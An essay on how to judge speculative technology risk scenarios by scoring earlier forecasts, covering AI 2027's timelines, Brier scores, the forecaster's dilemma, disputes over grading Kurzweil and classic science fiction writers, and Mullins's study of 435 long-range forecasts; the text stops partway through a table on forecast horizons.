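# Judging speculative technology risk scenarios by what became of earlier ones

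## What a technology risk scenario claims, and what it means for one to age well

A technology risk scenario is an account of how a technology could come to cause harm or upheaval. It combines claims about what engineers will build, who will use it, what will go wrong, when, and how badly. Military planners, climate scientists and AI researchers all write such accounts, often because the event they fear has few precedents and readers can find the weak point in a detailed story more easily than in a general worry. Decades later, some of these accounts look prescient and others look silly. Anyone deciding whether to take a new scenario seriously would want to know why, but this is hard to establish, partly because "it came true" can mean several things.

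### Scenario, forecast and warning

Take an invented case about delivery drones. As a scenario, it might run:

> By 2032, shops in every large city deliver parcels by drone, and nearly all the drones navigate by the same satellite signal. One evening a gang jams the signal over a port to cover a robbery. Four hundred drones fall into the streets, and within a month the government grounds every fleet in the country.

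As a forecast:

> There is a 10% chance that, before 1 January 2033, jamming of satellite navigation will bring down at least 100 delivery drones in one city on one day.

As a warning:

> Anyone with a jammer can bring down a whole fleet that steers by a single signal. Operators should fit a second navigation system before their fleets grow.

A forecast gives the probability that an event will happen by a fixed date. A warning has no date or probability, and its writer wants operators to act. If they do, the harm may never occur, so it is unfair to judge the warning only by what happened.

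The IPCC (2007), the United Nations panel on climate science, defined scenarios as plausible descriptions of possible futures, "alternative images without ascribed likelihoods". The IPCC's *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages* defines a forecast as a projection that someone has branded "most likely". Under these definitions, no outcome can refute an individual scenario, because its author never said that it would happen.

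*AI 2027*, a widely read scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025, does not fit that usage. It is a detailed story in which AI systems overtake human ability in 2027, with two alternative endings, in one of which AI kills nearly everyone. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, said on episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026) that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail. They wrote roughly what they thought most likely on the large points, such as the timing, whether the AI turns out misaligned and how far governments get involved, but they had to fill in particulars that they thought unlikely. For instance, they gave the AI one specific set of goals, which Lifland recalled thinking had perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right. He accepts that vaguer statements would have been more likely to be true, but the specific ones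 give other people something to dispute.

Lifland also described a problem with writing a scenario by choosing the most likely event at every step. Suppose some drastic event has a 3% chance of happening each month. The most likely story for any one month leaves it out, so a story built month by month never includes it. Yet over three years, if the months are independent, the chance of at least one such event is 1 − 0.97³⁶, or about two in three. A scenario with no surprises is therefore improbable, and pointing to one odd detail in *AI 2027* is a weak criticism. It is fairer to ask which of its sentences the authors meant as predictions.

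### Base rates, conditions and dates

A forecaster would normally start from a base rate to reach a number like the 10% above. The base rate is how often something has happened among comparable past cases, which are called the reference class. Suppose that records list 60 episodes of deliberate jamming near cities, and that aircraft of some kind came down in 3 of them. The base rate is then 5%. If the class includes only the 10 episodes with small drones in the air, the base rate might be 20%. Neither figure is a mistake, and much of the argument about base rates is about which class to use.

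The drone scenario also rests on an adoption assumption, which is an assumption about who will use a technology, how many of them and how soon. If shops never buy drones in quantity, there is no fleet to fall. A careful writer can make such an assumption explicit with a conditional forecast, a claim of the form "if A happens, B will follow", which can be judged only if A happened. In a current example from November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". (They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human ones without AI.) If governments or companies do slow down substantially, the forecast can't be counted as a hit or a miss, though people may disagree afterwards about whether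 a slowdown was "substantial".

Forecast dates can cause confusion because the most likely date, or mode, can differ from the median, the date that the event is as likely to come before as after. Suppose a forecaster gives an invention a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029, 8% in 2030 and 45% later or never. The mode is 2027, but the median is in 2030, when the cumulative chance passes 50%.

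According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the scenario's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his median to 2028 before publication, but the team kept the story in 2027 because that was still his modal year and because changing it "would be annoying". The same post also suggested reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast case. Newspapers later compared that mode with newer medians and reported the difference as a change of mind. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objected to the comparison and listed the group's past estimates. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to December 2030, a slip of about two and a half years that looks a year longer when measured from the year in the title.

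### Scoring a probability

A forecast of 10% is not wrong because the event happened. To judge it, one needs many such forecasts and a way of adding them up. The usual tool comes from Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the outcomes:

B = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − xᵢ)²

Here n is the number of events, pᵢ is the probability that the forecaster gave to event i, and xᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible score. Two invented forecasters and three events show how it works:

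| Event | Outcome | Bold forecaster | Squared gap | Cautious forecaster | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Happened | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.4 | 0.36 |
| Second | Did not happen | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Third | Did not happen | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| **Brier score** | | | **0.49** | | **0.16** |

The bold forecaster correctly predicted the first event and could keep citing that success. But over all three events, their score is about three times as bad as the cautious forecaster's, and much worse than the 0.25 that anyone gets by answering "50%" every time.

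The gap is squared so that forecasters get the best expected score by stating their honest probability. If an event's true chance is q and a forecaster states p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is smallest when p equals q. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a scheme that gives forecasters no reason to say anything other than what they think. His version adds the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2. Ten real rain forecasts in his paper scored 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who stated the base rate of 30% each time would have scored 0.42, which is the score to beat.

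The score has two limits when applied to risk scenarios. First, it hardly separates small probabilities. If a catastrophe has a true chance of 1%, a forecaster who says 0.1% scores worse than one who says 1% by only 0.00008 per forecast on average, which is too little to detect in any realistic number of cases. Second, most old scenarios give no probabilities, or only words such as "possibly", so a judge can only count what came true.

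### Four ways of being right

A scenario can come true in its mechanism, event, date or size. In the drone story, the mechanism is that jamming one shared signal disables many machines at once. The event is a fleet falling on a city, the date is 2032, and the size is four hundred drones and a national ban. If a gang jams the signal over a port in 2032, as in the story, but only five drones fall because few shops ever bought any, the scenario is right about the mechanism but badly wrong about the size.

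A prediction can miss its date by a little or a lot, so the judge has to choose how much error to allow. Kott and Perconti, in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018), describe a study in which Fye and coworkers counted a forecast as successful if the event came within 30% of the forecast's whole horizon. Under that rule, a prediction made in 2000 for 2020 passes if the event comes at any time from 2014 to 2026. A judge can also measure the delay directly, as Lifland and Kokotajlo did for the first part of their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They found most of the qualitative predictions on schedule, but the measured quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. At 65%, a year of the scenario takes about eighteen months. Judges who agree on that delay may still disagree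 on whether to mark the prediction "wrong" or "right but late".

Which of the four matters most depends on the decision. An engineer choosing whether to fit a second navigation system mostly needs the mechanism to be right. A government weighing a national ban also needs the size to be right, and a scenario with a sound mechanism can still mislead it badly about the size.

### Why famous cases prove little

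Recalling a few old scenarios is a poor way to judge whether such scenarios deserve trust, because nobody remembers the hundreds of forecasts that were neither striking nor embarrassing. Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed the record of long-range forecasting for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in 2019, found that most of the argument about whether it works relies on selected examples. People who think it works list a few forecasts that look prescient, and might cite the 1996 warning about what is now called ransomware. People who think it hopeless list a few that failed badly, and might cite the scenario in which Bitcoin alone overheats the planet. Even if every example is accurate, we can't use them to work out how often forecasts succeed.

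Even judges who remember accurately will favour whoever always predicts disaster if they look only at cases where disaster struck. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) showed this with a simulation of 10,000 outcomes. One artificial forecaster reported the true average behind each outcome. A second always added 2.5 to that average, on a scale where about 95% of outcomes fall between −2 and 2. Over all the outcomes, the first forecaster's average error was 0.64 and the second's was 2.51. But on the highest 5% of outcomes, the second did better, with an average error of 1.16 against 1.35.

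*Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), by Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang, argues that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement, because people who make such predictions tend to make extreme predictions in general. Its evidence is a formal model, two laboratory experiments and the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economists. One economist in the survey, Sung Won Sohn, was among the few to foresee a period of high inflation. In the two preceding periods he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55, according to Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*. These were short-range forecasts of inflation and interest rates, so the finding applies to thirty-year technology scenarios only by analogy, but it is still a good reason not to treat one famous correct prediction as proof of a forecaster's judgement.

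One partial remedy is to score whole collections of forecasts, including misses and uneventful cases. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) explains that forecasts should be grouped by what people predicted, never by what happened. For example, one can take all the years for which a forecaster put the chance of a financial crisis at 10% and check whether a crisis came in about a tenth of them. Looking only at the years with a crisis makes a forecaster who always predicts one look accurate, because it leaves out the false alarms.

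The collection should also leave out forecasts that are not yet due. A forecast that something will happen by 2040 can be confirmed this year but not refuted until 2040, so scoring it early can only add a hit. Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, measured this effect on 2,018 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Only 35 had deadlines still to come, but including them raised the apparent frequency of events, for given forecasts, by about 1.5 percentage points.

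Even a fairly chosen set of predictions can be hard to interpret. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, commissioned a scoring of predictions from the non-fiction of three science fiction writers. He chose them because their fame did not depend on having been right. Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022) reports that, leaving ambiguous cases aside, Isaac Asimov got 44% right, Arthur C. Clarke 47% and Robert Heinlein 32%. Karnofsky thought Asimov's result was impressive because his predictions were detailed and not obvious, but conceded that he had no benchmark. Muehlhauser sees the same problem in the field generally, since anyone can build up a good record with easy predictions, such as that the world's population will exceed five billion. He looked for a study of a large and varied set of forecasts, looking at least ten years ahead, that avoided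 this and several other flaws, and found none.

The other partial remedy is to compare cases that differ in one feature, such as two scenarios about the same technology with different assumptions about its adoption. Unlike a percentage, this can suggest why one held up and the other did not. But few pairs differ in only one feature, and someone still has to choose which pairs to compare, so the results are better treated as leads than as proof.

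An assessor first splits a scenario into claims that someone could score, then checks whether it has the features that went with accuracy in large studies of past forecasts. Next, the assessor compares the claims with base rates and measured trends, works out which claims depend on which others, and tests the scenario's assumptions about adoption. Finally, if a predicted harm did not occur, the assessor finds out why before counting the prediction as a miss.

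## Splitting a scenario into claims that can be scored

The assessor first splits the drone story into statements that could each prove false, noting each one's subject, threshold, date and any condition it depends on. Otherwise, a judge in 2033 might find the story only partly true. Shops might deliver by drone in most large cities but not all, or a fleet might fall without a ban following.

### Making the list

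| Subject | Threshold | Date | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery by drone | Shops deliver daily in every city of over a million people | End of 2032 | None |
| Navigation | At least 90% of delivery drones rely on the same satellite signal | End of 2032 | Shops use delivery drones |
| Fall of a fleet | Jamming brings down at least 400 drones in one city in one evening | End of 2032 | None |
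| National ban | The government grounds every delivery fleet | Within 31 days of the fall | A fleet has fallen |

The story gives the 400 drones and the month. The assessor has to supply the million people and the 90%, because "large city" and "nearly all" could mean many things. The list omits the robbery, which looks like a detail the author added to make the story concrete. If the author is alive and willing to answer, asking is better than guessing.

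The forecast of a ban is conditional, so it isn't scored if no fleet falls. Armstrong and Sotala, who sorted predictions about AI by type, give the similar example that mass unemployment will follow if we build a human-level AI that is cheap to run and easy to copy.

Next, the assessor removes any claim that was already true when the author wrote the scenario. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) graded several hundred old forecasts for Open Philanthropy, including one from a 1964 report that expected soldiers to have a "lightweight, rocket-type personnel armament" by 1984. The bazooka, which fits that description, dates from 1942. The same report expected "general immunizations" against viral and bacterial diseases by 2000, though vaccines against particular diseases had been generally available since the early 1900s. Mullins's analysts suspected that they were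 misreading these forecasts, and they may have been. Taken at face value, though, the forecasts earn the forecaster no credit.

### Fixing the rule before checking

A resolution rule sets out what evidence will decide each claim. Writing it before looking up the outcome prevents an assessor from choosing, perhaps unknowingly, the reading that gives the answer they prefer. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) includes a checklist for new forecasting questions that also works for old scenarios. It covers whether the key terms are defined and whether the date and the source that will settle the question are unambiguous. A source that reports a number passes, but a question about whether someone "endorsed" something probably fails because people can disagree about what counts as endorsing.

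The threshold often matters more than anything else in the rule. In an example from Mullins, a forecast that flying cars would exist by 2010 came true because engineers had built some by then, but a forecast that they would be commonplace by 2010 failed. Risk scenarios usually depend on the technology being common, since a handful of drones can't do much damage to a city. The rule should therefore define "common" with a number, such as one household in twenty.

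The rule also has to set how late an event can be and still count. Mullins used the 30% window described earlier, so a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 passes if the event falls between 1997 and 2003. A forecast made in 1970 for 2000 gets nine years on either side. Where the forecaster gave a range of dates, Mullins used that range instead.

Mullins also recorded a signed error, the year of the event minus the forecast year. A technology forecast for 1990 that arrived in 1987 has an error of −3 years. A negative average means that a forecaster tends to expect things too late, and a positive average means too early. Errors of −6 and +6 average to zero, so the average size of the errors, ignoring the sign, is also needed. Neither average includes events that never happened, because these have no date. A forecaster with three near-perfect hits and forty forecasts of events that never happened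 would have a tiny average error, so the number of such events should be reported too.

Scoring a forecast by when the event happened works better for inventions than for quantities. Suppose someone forecasts in 1990 that a city will have 5 million people in 2000. The city passes 5 million in 1996 and has 5.2 million in 2000. The forecast was only 4% off, but it fails Mullins's test because the city passed 5 million a year before the window opened. Muehlhauser, who commissioned the study for Open Philanthropy, complained that it treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen, which led to counterintuitive verdicts in many cases. For a quantity, it seems better to fix the year and set a tolerance on the number.

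### Vague, uncheckable and unquantified claims

Muehlhauser collected forecasts that nobody can grade as they stand. One from 1964 predicted that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, and he asks how accurate they would have to be to count as reliable. Another from the same year predicted that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. What we now call the internet grew steadily from the late 1960s, so that prediction could have come true in different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people.

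The weather forecast could be rewritten like this:

> In at least one calendar year from 1972 to 1988, the US government's next-day rain forecasts for Chicago will have a Brier score at least a third lower than that of a forecast giving the city's long-run frequency of rain every day. This claim will be scored using the government's own verification records.

A reader can now look up the answer, but the assessor has invented most of the claim's content. The 1964 forecasters may have been thinking of five-day forecasts, or of hurricanes, and the verdict could be different for those. The assessor can guard against this by writing a lenient version and a strict one before checking either. If both get the same verdict, the vagueness did not affect the result. Muehlhauser similarly says that an imprecise forecast can still be graded if every reasonable reading of it is true, or every one is false.

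For a claim that would take too long to define, he describes another method, naming a judge in advance and forecasting the judge's decision. The forecasting site Metaculus used it to ask whether two groups would produce "fairly convincing evidence" of a new kind of nuclear reaction by the end of 2018. Two named people would settle the question, and three named physicists would vote if those two disagreed. With this method, a forecaster has to predict how the judges will interpret the evidence as well as what the evidence will be.

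Even a precisely worded forecast may still be impossible to score. A 1967 forecast said that about 232 million people aged 14 and over would live in the United States by 2000. The graders found two sources, but they disagreed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and over. Other forecasts concerned Yugoslavia or the Soviet Union, which no longer exist. Mullins verified 435 of the 761 forecasts that looked gradable and left out the rest because time was short or the evidence was not good enough.

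Claims without stated probabilities are also hard to score. Muehlhauser points out that being right half the time means something very different for a forecaster who was 90% sure than for one who was 50% sure. Their Brier scores would be 0.41 and 0.25. If the author wrote only "likely" or "possibly", no one can tell which score is fair.

Mullins dealt with such words by fixing their meanings beforehand. "Several" meant 4 to 10, and "significant" growth meant more than 15%. "Likely" and "probably" counted as predictions that the event would happen, while statements that something "may" or "could" happen did not count as forecasts. These choices are somewhat arbitrary, but they apply equally to every forecaster. However, Mullins also treated a stated chance of 40% or less as a prediction that the event would not happen, which would be badly wrong for risk scenarios. Someone who gave a 10% chance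 of a drone disaster would be marked as having predicted no disaster. It is better to keep the stated probability and use the Brier score.

### A second grader and a naive forecast

Two people should grade the list separately and then compare their grades, because informed readers often disagree about how to grade a single sentence. Arb Research, the firm that scored the three science fiction writers for Karnofsky, offered to pay for corrections, and some of the resulting arguments are in the comments on Karnofsky's post. Heinlein predicted in 1949 that a continent-wide radar net, run by an electronic "brain", would control all aircraft. Arb had marked this as correct, apparently because of autopilots and a military command post. After a reader objected, Arb's data collector changed the verdict to "ambiguous", though the reader still thought the prediction was a complete miss.

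Another reader asked why Asimov would have predicted in 1990 that people would build permanent cities in space within ten years. The data collector checked the book, found that the passage gave no date more precise than the year 3000, and moved the prediction to the unresolved list. A grader who sees only extracted quotations would not catch that kind of error, so both graders need the original pages.

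The last step is to compare the score with that of a naive forecast. Muehlhauser suggests using a poll of educated people taken when the forecast was made, or a straight-line continuation of the existing trend. A simpler baseline is that nothing changes. The comparison matters especially after splitting, which can produce claims that take no foresight to get right. Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist whose predictions many people have graded, wrote that by 2009 "intelligent roads" would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. A volunteer who graded this as two predictions marked the intelligent roads false and the conventional roads true. That gives Kurzweil 50%, while a forecast of no change would have scored 100%.

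Mullins tried a different comparison, with a random guesser. The model assumes that an event is equally likely to happen in any of 59 years, which is the longest forecast in the study (36 years) plus the largest error (23 years). For a forecast that looks t years ahead, the 30% window is 1 + 0.6t years wide, so a guess succeeds with probability (1 + 0.6t)/59. The average over all values of t from 1 to 36 is about 21%. With a 50% window, the guesser would succeed 33% of the time, and with a 100% window, 60% of the time. A hit rate therefore means little until we know the window. Muehlhauser did not find this model convincing. An obvious weakness is that it assumes every event will happen within the 59 years, but some events, such as flying cars becoming common, may never happen.

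### How Kurzweil gets 86% or 7%

The scoring rule alone can change a result a great deal. Dan Luu, a software engineer who has graded several well-known futurists on his blog, scored nine predictions that the programmer Steve Yegge made in 2004. Taken as written, 4.5 of the nine (50%) were right. When Luu gave credit for being right about the direction of change, the score rose to between 7 and 8 (more than 75%).

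The grades for Kurzweil differ far more:

| Grader | Predictions | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 for 2009 | 86% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | The 2009 predictions, split into 172 | 42% |
| A separate group of volunteers | The same 172 | 30% |
| Luu | 59 from a Wikipedia list, for 1985 to 2019 | 7% |

The 86% comes from Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, which reviews his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He marked 115 predictions correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. Kurzweil had earlier counted only 108 predictions in the same book and put 102 of them (94%) in the top two categories, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*.

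Lateness explains little of the gap. The "essentially correct" group is mostly predictions that Kurzweil expected to come true within a few years, and without that group he would still score 78%. AI for Good quotes him saying that 86% were correct "to the year", but his own count does not support this. Kurzweil's allowance for lateness is also fairly normal. One critic mocked his prediction that a top supercomputer would reach 20 quadrillion operations per second by 2009. IBM was planning to start up such a machine in 2012, which would be just inside Mullins's window for a forecast made in 1999.

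How ordinary words are interpreted matters much more. Kurzweil marked his prediction that "most portable computers do not have keyboards" as correct because he counted music players and cameras as computers. He also marked as correct his prediction that computers would commonly be embedded in clothing, and his evidence included a jacket with 18 pockets for carrying gadgets. He argues that nobody should interpret a prediction from the 1990s using today's marketing categories, and that "common" does not mean universal. Those principles are reasonable, but they don't justify counting a device carried in a pocket as a computer embedded in clothing.

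Outside graders gave the same book much lower marks. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) asked volunteers to rate 172 statements on a five-point scale from true to false. Among his nine direct volunteers, 42% of ratings were true or weakly true and 46% were false or weakly false. In a second group, recruited by another organiser, the figures were 30% and 57%. Each group marked slightly more than a tenth as impossible to decide. One commenter suggested that the volunteers may not have known about the latest technology, which would make these scores too low.

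Luu graded a different set of predictions, taken from a Wikipedia list because Kurzweil's business partner Peter Diamandis had cited it alongside the 86% figure. That list includes many predictions for 2019, which seem to have been worse than the ones for 2009. According to Karnofsky, a later round of volunteer grading found 52% of the 2019 predictions flatly false. So part of the gap between 86% and 7% comes from the difference in predictions rather than in strictness.

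Luu required every part of a compound statement to be true. One item on the list was that massively parallel neural nets and genetic algorithms would be in wide use by 2019. Neural nets were, but Luu marked the item wrong because of the "and". Another item was that people would use personal computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books. Luu accepted only the book-sized computers and marked the item wrong, whereas Kurzweil had marked a similar prediction, in his own wording, "essentially correct".

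Some of Kurzweil's defenders say that bold predictions deserve credit even when few come true. Luu replies that this would hold only if the correct predictions were bold too, and Kurzweil's few correct ones were dull. One was that the world economy would not collapse. Another was that cochlear implants would be widely used, which required only that their use keep growing slowly. Anyone who believed the whole list would also have expected self-driving cars everywhere, household robots and convincing virtual sex by 2019.

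His grading has weaknesses too. He worked alone and left some items unchecked because he thought they could not change the result. He also marked at least one prediction, about computers that make art, as wrong even though he called it "maybe arguably technically true", because it was not close in spirit. That is hard to reconcile with grading statements as written. I would not use either extreme. The volunteers' 30% to 42% is probably the best available estimate for the 2009 predictions, because neither group was grading its own work and both could give partial credit.

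Kurzweil has bet Mitch Kapor that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for human in conversation. If one first passes in 2033, he says, Kapor should get the money, but Kurzweil's picture of the future will have been closer to the truth than that of his critics, who say such things are centuries away or will never happen. This is his most interesting defence, and it is a good argument for someone deciding whether to prepare at all, but it doesn't help someone who has to decide when.

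### Why Luu and Karnofsky disagree

Karnofsky called the record of Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein "fine" on the basis of percentages that leave out every prediction Arb had marked "ambiguous or near miss". Luu objects that a near miss is still a miss. Arb put the two kinds in one category, so we can't remove only the ambiguous ones, but we can find the lowest possible score by counting them all as misses:

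| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Karnofsky's figure | Lowest figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

This lowers Asimov's score by nine points and the other two scores by less. Luu accepts that even after such a correction, all three would score well above the futurists he graded himself.

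Luu's more serious objection is that many of the answers Arb scored as right were not predictions. Arb gave full marks to a passage saying that the computer's ability to foster creativity "may well" be used to the fullest, and to a series of questions about whether computers would make sport less interesting. Luu would have excluded both, and Mullins would have excluded the first because of the word "may". Most of the predictions also lacked dates, so Arb filled in the average time span from the same author's dated predictions. An assessor following the procedure above would have to drop the undated predictions or report them separately.

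Karnofsky partly answers this with a much stricter selection, limited to predictions about technology alone, with a definite date, that the scorers thought had gone beyond the trends of the time. Asimov got 5 right and 1 wrong, Clarke 6 and 5, and Heinlein 0 and 1. Together that is 11 out of 18, or 11 out of 25 if the doubtful ones all count as misses. The sample is tiny, the scorers judged difficulty in hindsight, and Luu might well mark wrong some of the 11 counted as right. Still, a substantial share of the predictions were scored as correct even after the vague and easy ones were removed.

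Karnofsky and Luu also want the score for different purposes. Karnofsky was answering people who say that long-range prediction is hopeless and therefore dismiss forecasts that AI could transform the world this century. To answer them, he only had to show that thoughtful people sometimes get hard predictions right, as Asimov and Clarke seem to have done. Heinlein got 1 of his 17 difficult predictions right, a record Karnofsky calls bad. Luu was asking how far anyone should rely on a futurist's statements, which can't be measured by a score that includes predictions hedged with "may well".

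Luu also complains that nearly all of Karnofsky's doubtful choices raise the score, and that they favour a conclusion Karnofsky already held. This seems a fair criticism of the headline percentages, but less so of the stricter selection. The simplest protection is for the assessor to publish both a strict and a lenient score for the same list, as Luu did for Yegge, so that readers can see how much the verdict depends on the scoring rule.

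## Which features went with accuracy in large studies of past forecasts

Most claims in a new scenario cannot be scored yet, but an assessor can see how the author arrived at each claim, what it is about and how far ahead its date is. Several teams have scored large collections of old forecasts to find out whether features like these went with accuracy. Forecasts that continued a measured trend were mostly more accurate than expert opinion, and forecasts about computing were more accurate than those about other technologies. The evidence for both findings is weaker than the published statistics make it appear, and the teams left out some features that matter a great deal in risk scenarios.

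### Method and subject in 435 old forecasts

Mullins covered the widest range of subjects. The study started from 17 reports, published between 1964 and 2000 by bodies such as NASA, the UN and the Club of Rome, and dropped one that only repeated other people's forecasts. Of the 435 forecasts that the analysts verified from the other 16, all looking at least ten years ahead, 152 (35%) had come true within the allowed window. The rate varied with the forecasters' method:

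| Method | Came true in time | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trends (continuing a measured series) | 38 of 80 | 48% |
| Qualitative trends (judging a direction without one) | 15 of 37 | 41% |
| Mathematical models | 41 of 109 | 38% |
| Gaming and scenarios (working through imagined futures) | 40 of 133 | 30% |
| Expert opinion | 10 of 61 | 16% |

The remaining 15 forecasts are too few to conclude much from. Seven came from one report on farming that mixed several methods, and all seven were right.

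Expert opinion also did worst on dates. Among events that happened, the average error was about 5 years for models and measured trends, 7 for scenarios and 10 for experts. The events experts forecast happened six years earlier than predicted, on average. But over the whole sample, forecasters were about as likely to expect an event too soon as too late, so this study gives an assessor no general reason to move a scenario's dates later.

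Differences between subjects were mostly small. Forecasts about population came true 41% of the time, natural resources 40%, technology 37%, energy 31% and the environment 29%. Only the economy stood out, at 19%. But more than half of the economic forecasts came from scenario exercises, which did fairly badly on other subjects too, so it is unclear from this sample whether economies are unusually hard to predict or the method was at fault.

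The study's test doesn't support one of its headline findings, that every method beat an uninformed guess. Mullins's team assumed that each method was at least as good as a random guesser, which had a 21% success rate, and looked for evidence that it was worse. They found none and concluded that all the methods were better. But expert opinion scored 17% in this test (which left out a few extreme errors), below the guesser. If we instead look for evidence that each method was better than guessing, expert opinion fails and the other four methods in the table pass. Even scenarios pass comfortably, since a guesser would do as well less than once in a hundred tries.

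The team also tried to build a formula that would predict a forecast's accuracy from up to four of its features, including method, subject, horizon and where the forecast came from. No formula met their standard, which was to account for at least 80% of the variation in the errors. That standard was very demanding, and a feature could fall far short of it and still be a useful clue. The errors were also errors in timing, which exist only for events that happened. So the failure shows that nobody should expect a precise formula for how late a prediction will be, but it is little evidence of whether some kinds of prediction come true more often than others.

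### Checking the advantage of measured trends

The finding that matters most for risk scenarios is the gap between measured trends and scenario exercises, 48% against 30%. A standard check divides the gap by the amount of variation that chance alone would produce:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' success rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of forecasts, and p is the success rate of both groups together, 78 out of 213, or 0.366. The gap is 0.475 − 0.301 = 0.174. Dividing it by its standard error, about 0.068, gives a z of about 2.6. By convention, a z above 1.96 is statistically significant, and chance would produce a gap this large about once in a hundred times. Mullins used a different test and also found the gap statistically significant.

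The calculation treats the 213 forecasts as independent, like separate coin flips. They are not, because forecasts in one report share authors, data and assumptions. If the authors misjudge economic growth, dozens of their forecasts can fail together. Nearly all the forecasts in this comparison come from six reports:

| Report | Method | Came true in time | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA, *Outlook for Space* | Measured trends | 19 of 28 | 68% |
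| UN, on urban and rural population | Measured trends | 17 of 40 | 43% |
| UN Food and Agriculture Organization, on farming | Measured trends | 2 of 10 | 20% |
| Kahn and Wiener, *The Year 2000* | Scenarios | 12 of 32 | 38% |
| Workshop on Alternative Energy Strategies | Scenarios | 5 of 15 | 33% |
| OECD, *Facing the Future* | Scenarios | 19 of 76 | 25% |

(The study's breakdown by report accounts for only 78 of the 80 trend forecasts.)

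Success rates vary far more among the three trend reports than between the two methods. Without the NASA report, the success rate for trends drops to 19 out of 50, or 38%, and z falls to about 1.0. With all six reports weighted equally, the trend reports average 43% and the scenario reports 32%. That gap of about 11 points could easily be due to chance, because with only three widely varying reports on each side, its standard error is about 14 points.

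It is unclear why NASA's report did so well. The report may have used good data, or the space technology of the 1970s may have been unusually easy to extrapolate. The analysts may also have graded it generously, since they had to interpret every one of its forecasts to some degree, and 79% of the forecasts needed "moderate" interpretation, compared with 37% in the sample as a whole.

The poor result for experts has a similar weakness. All but one of the 61 expert forecasts come from a 1964 survey by RAND, an American research organisation. That survey includes the bazooka forecast, which is counted as a failure in the 16% figure because the weapon arrived 42 years before the predicted date. If the analysts misread such forecasts, the experts did better than their score. The figure for qualitative trends also comes from a single report, again by NASA. The table of methods therefore largely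 compares particular reports.

I still expect forecasts based on measured trends to be somewhat more accurate than unaided opinion, because studies of other kinds of forecast suggest the same. Mullins cites several, on markets, company earnings and medical outcomes. In one, experts who adjusted quantitative forecasts made them less accurate. But most of the forecasts in these studies covered only a few years, and this evidence doesn't justify a precise figure such as "18 points better than scenarios".

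### Experts on "whether" and trends on "when"

An earlier study by the same group, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), covered only technology. It compared about 300 forecasts on nine attributes, including the technology's field, its maturity and the type of publication. Only method and horizon had a statistically significant effect. Quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. The group later extended its collection to 1,055 verified forecasts. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), the larger sample gave the same result for both attributes, and the group was again unable to build a formula for predicting accuracy.

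Fye and colleagues also found that quantitative forecasts were the most accurate on dates, but expert forecasts were the most likely to come true at some point, on time or not. They concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will occur and quantitative methods are best for predicting when. This is plausible, since a specialist may know which designs can work without knowing when anyone will pay to build them.

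If this rule were reliable, an assessor could trust a specialist's account of what might go wrong and take the date from a trend. But Mullins later found that forecasts from trends did better on whether an event would happen at all. With extreme errors excluded, the event eventually happened for 19 of 58 expert forecasts (33%) and 52 of 78 forecasts from measured trends (67%). Nearly all those expert forecasts come from the RAND survey, so this does not refute the earlier finding. But the rule is not reliable enough to use, because it worked in one collection of forecasts and failed in another.

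### Why the studies disagree about horizon

Fye's group found that forecasts got worse as they looked further ahead, while Mullins found no difference. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* gives the figures from the earlier study, which can be set beside the later ones:

| Years ahead | Fye and colleagues | Mullins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 38–39% | No forecasts |
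| 6 to 10 | 38–39% | 34% (ten years only) |
| 11 to 20 | 14% | 33% |
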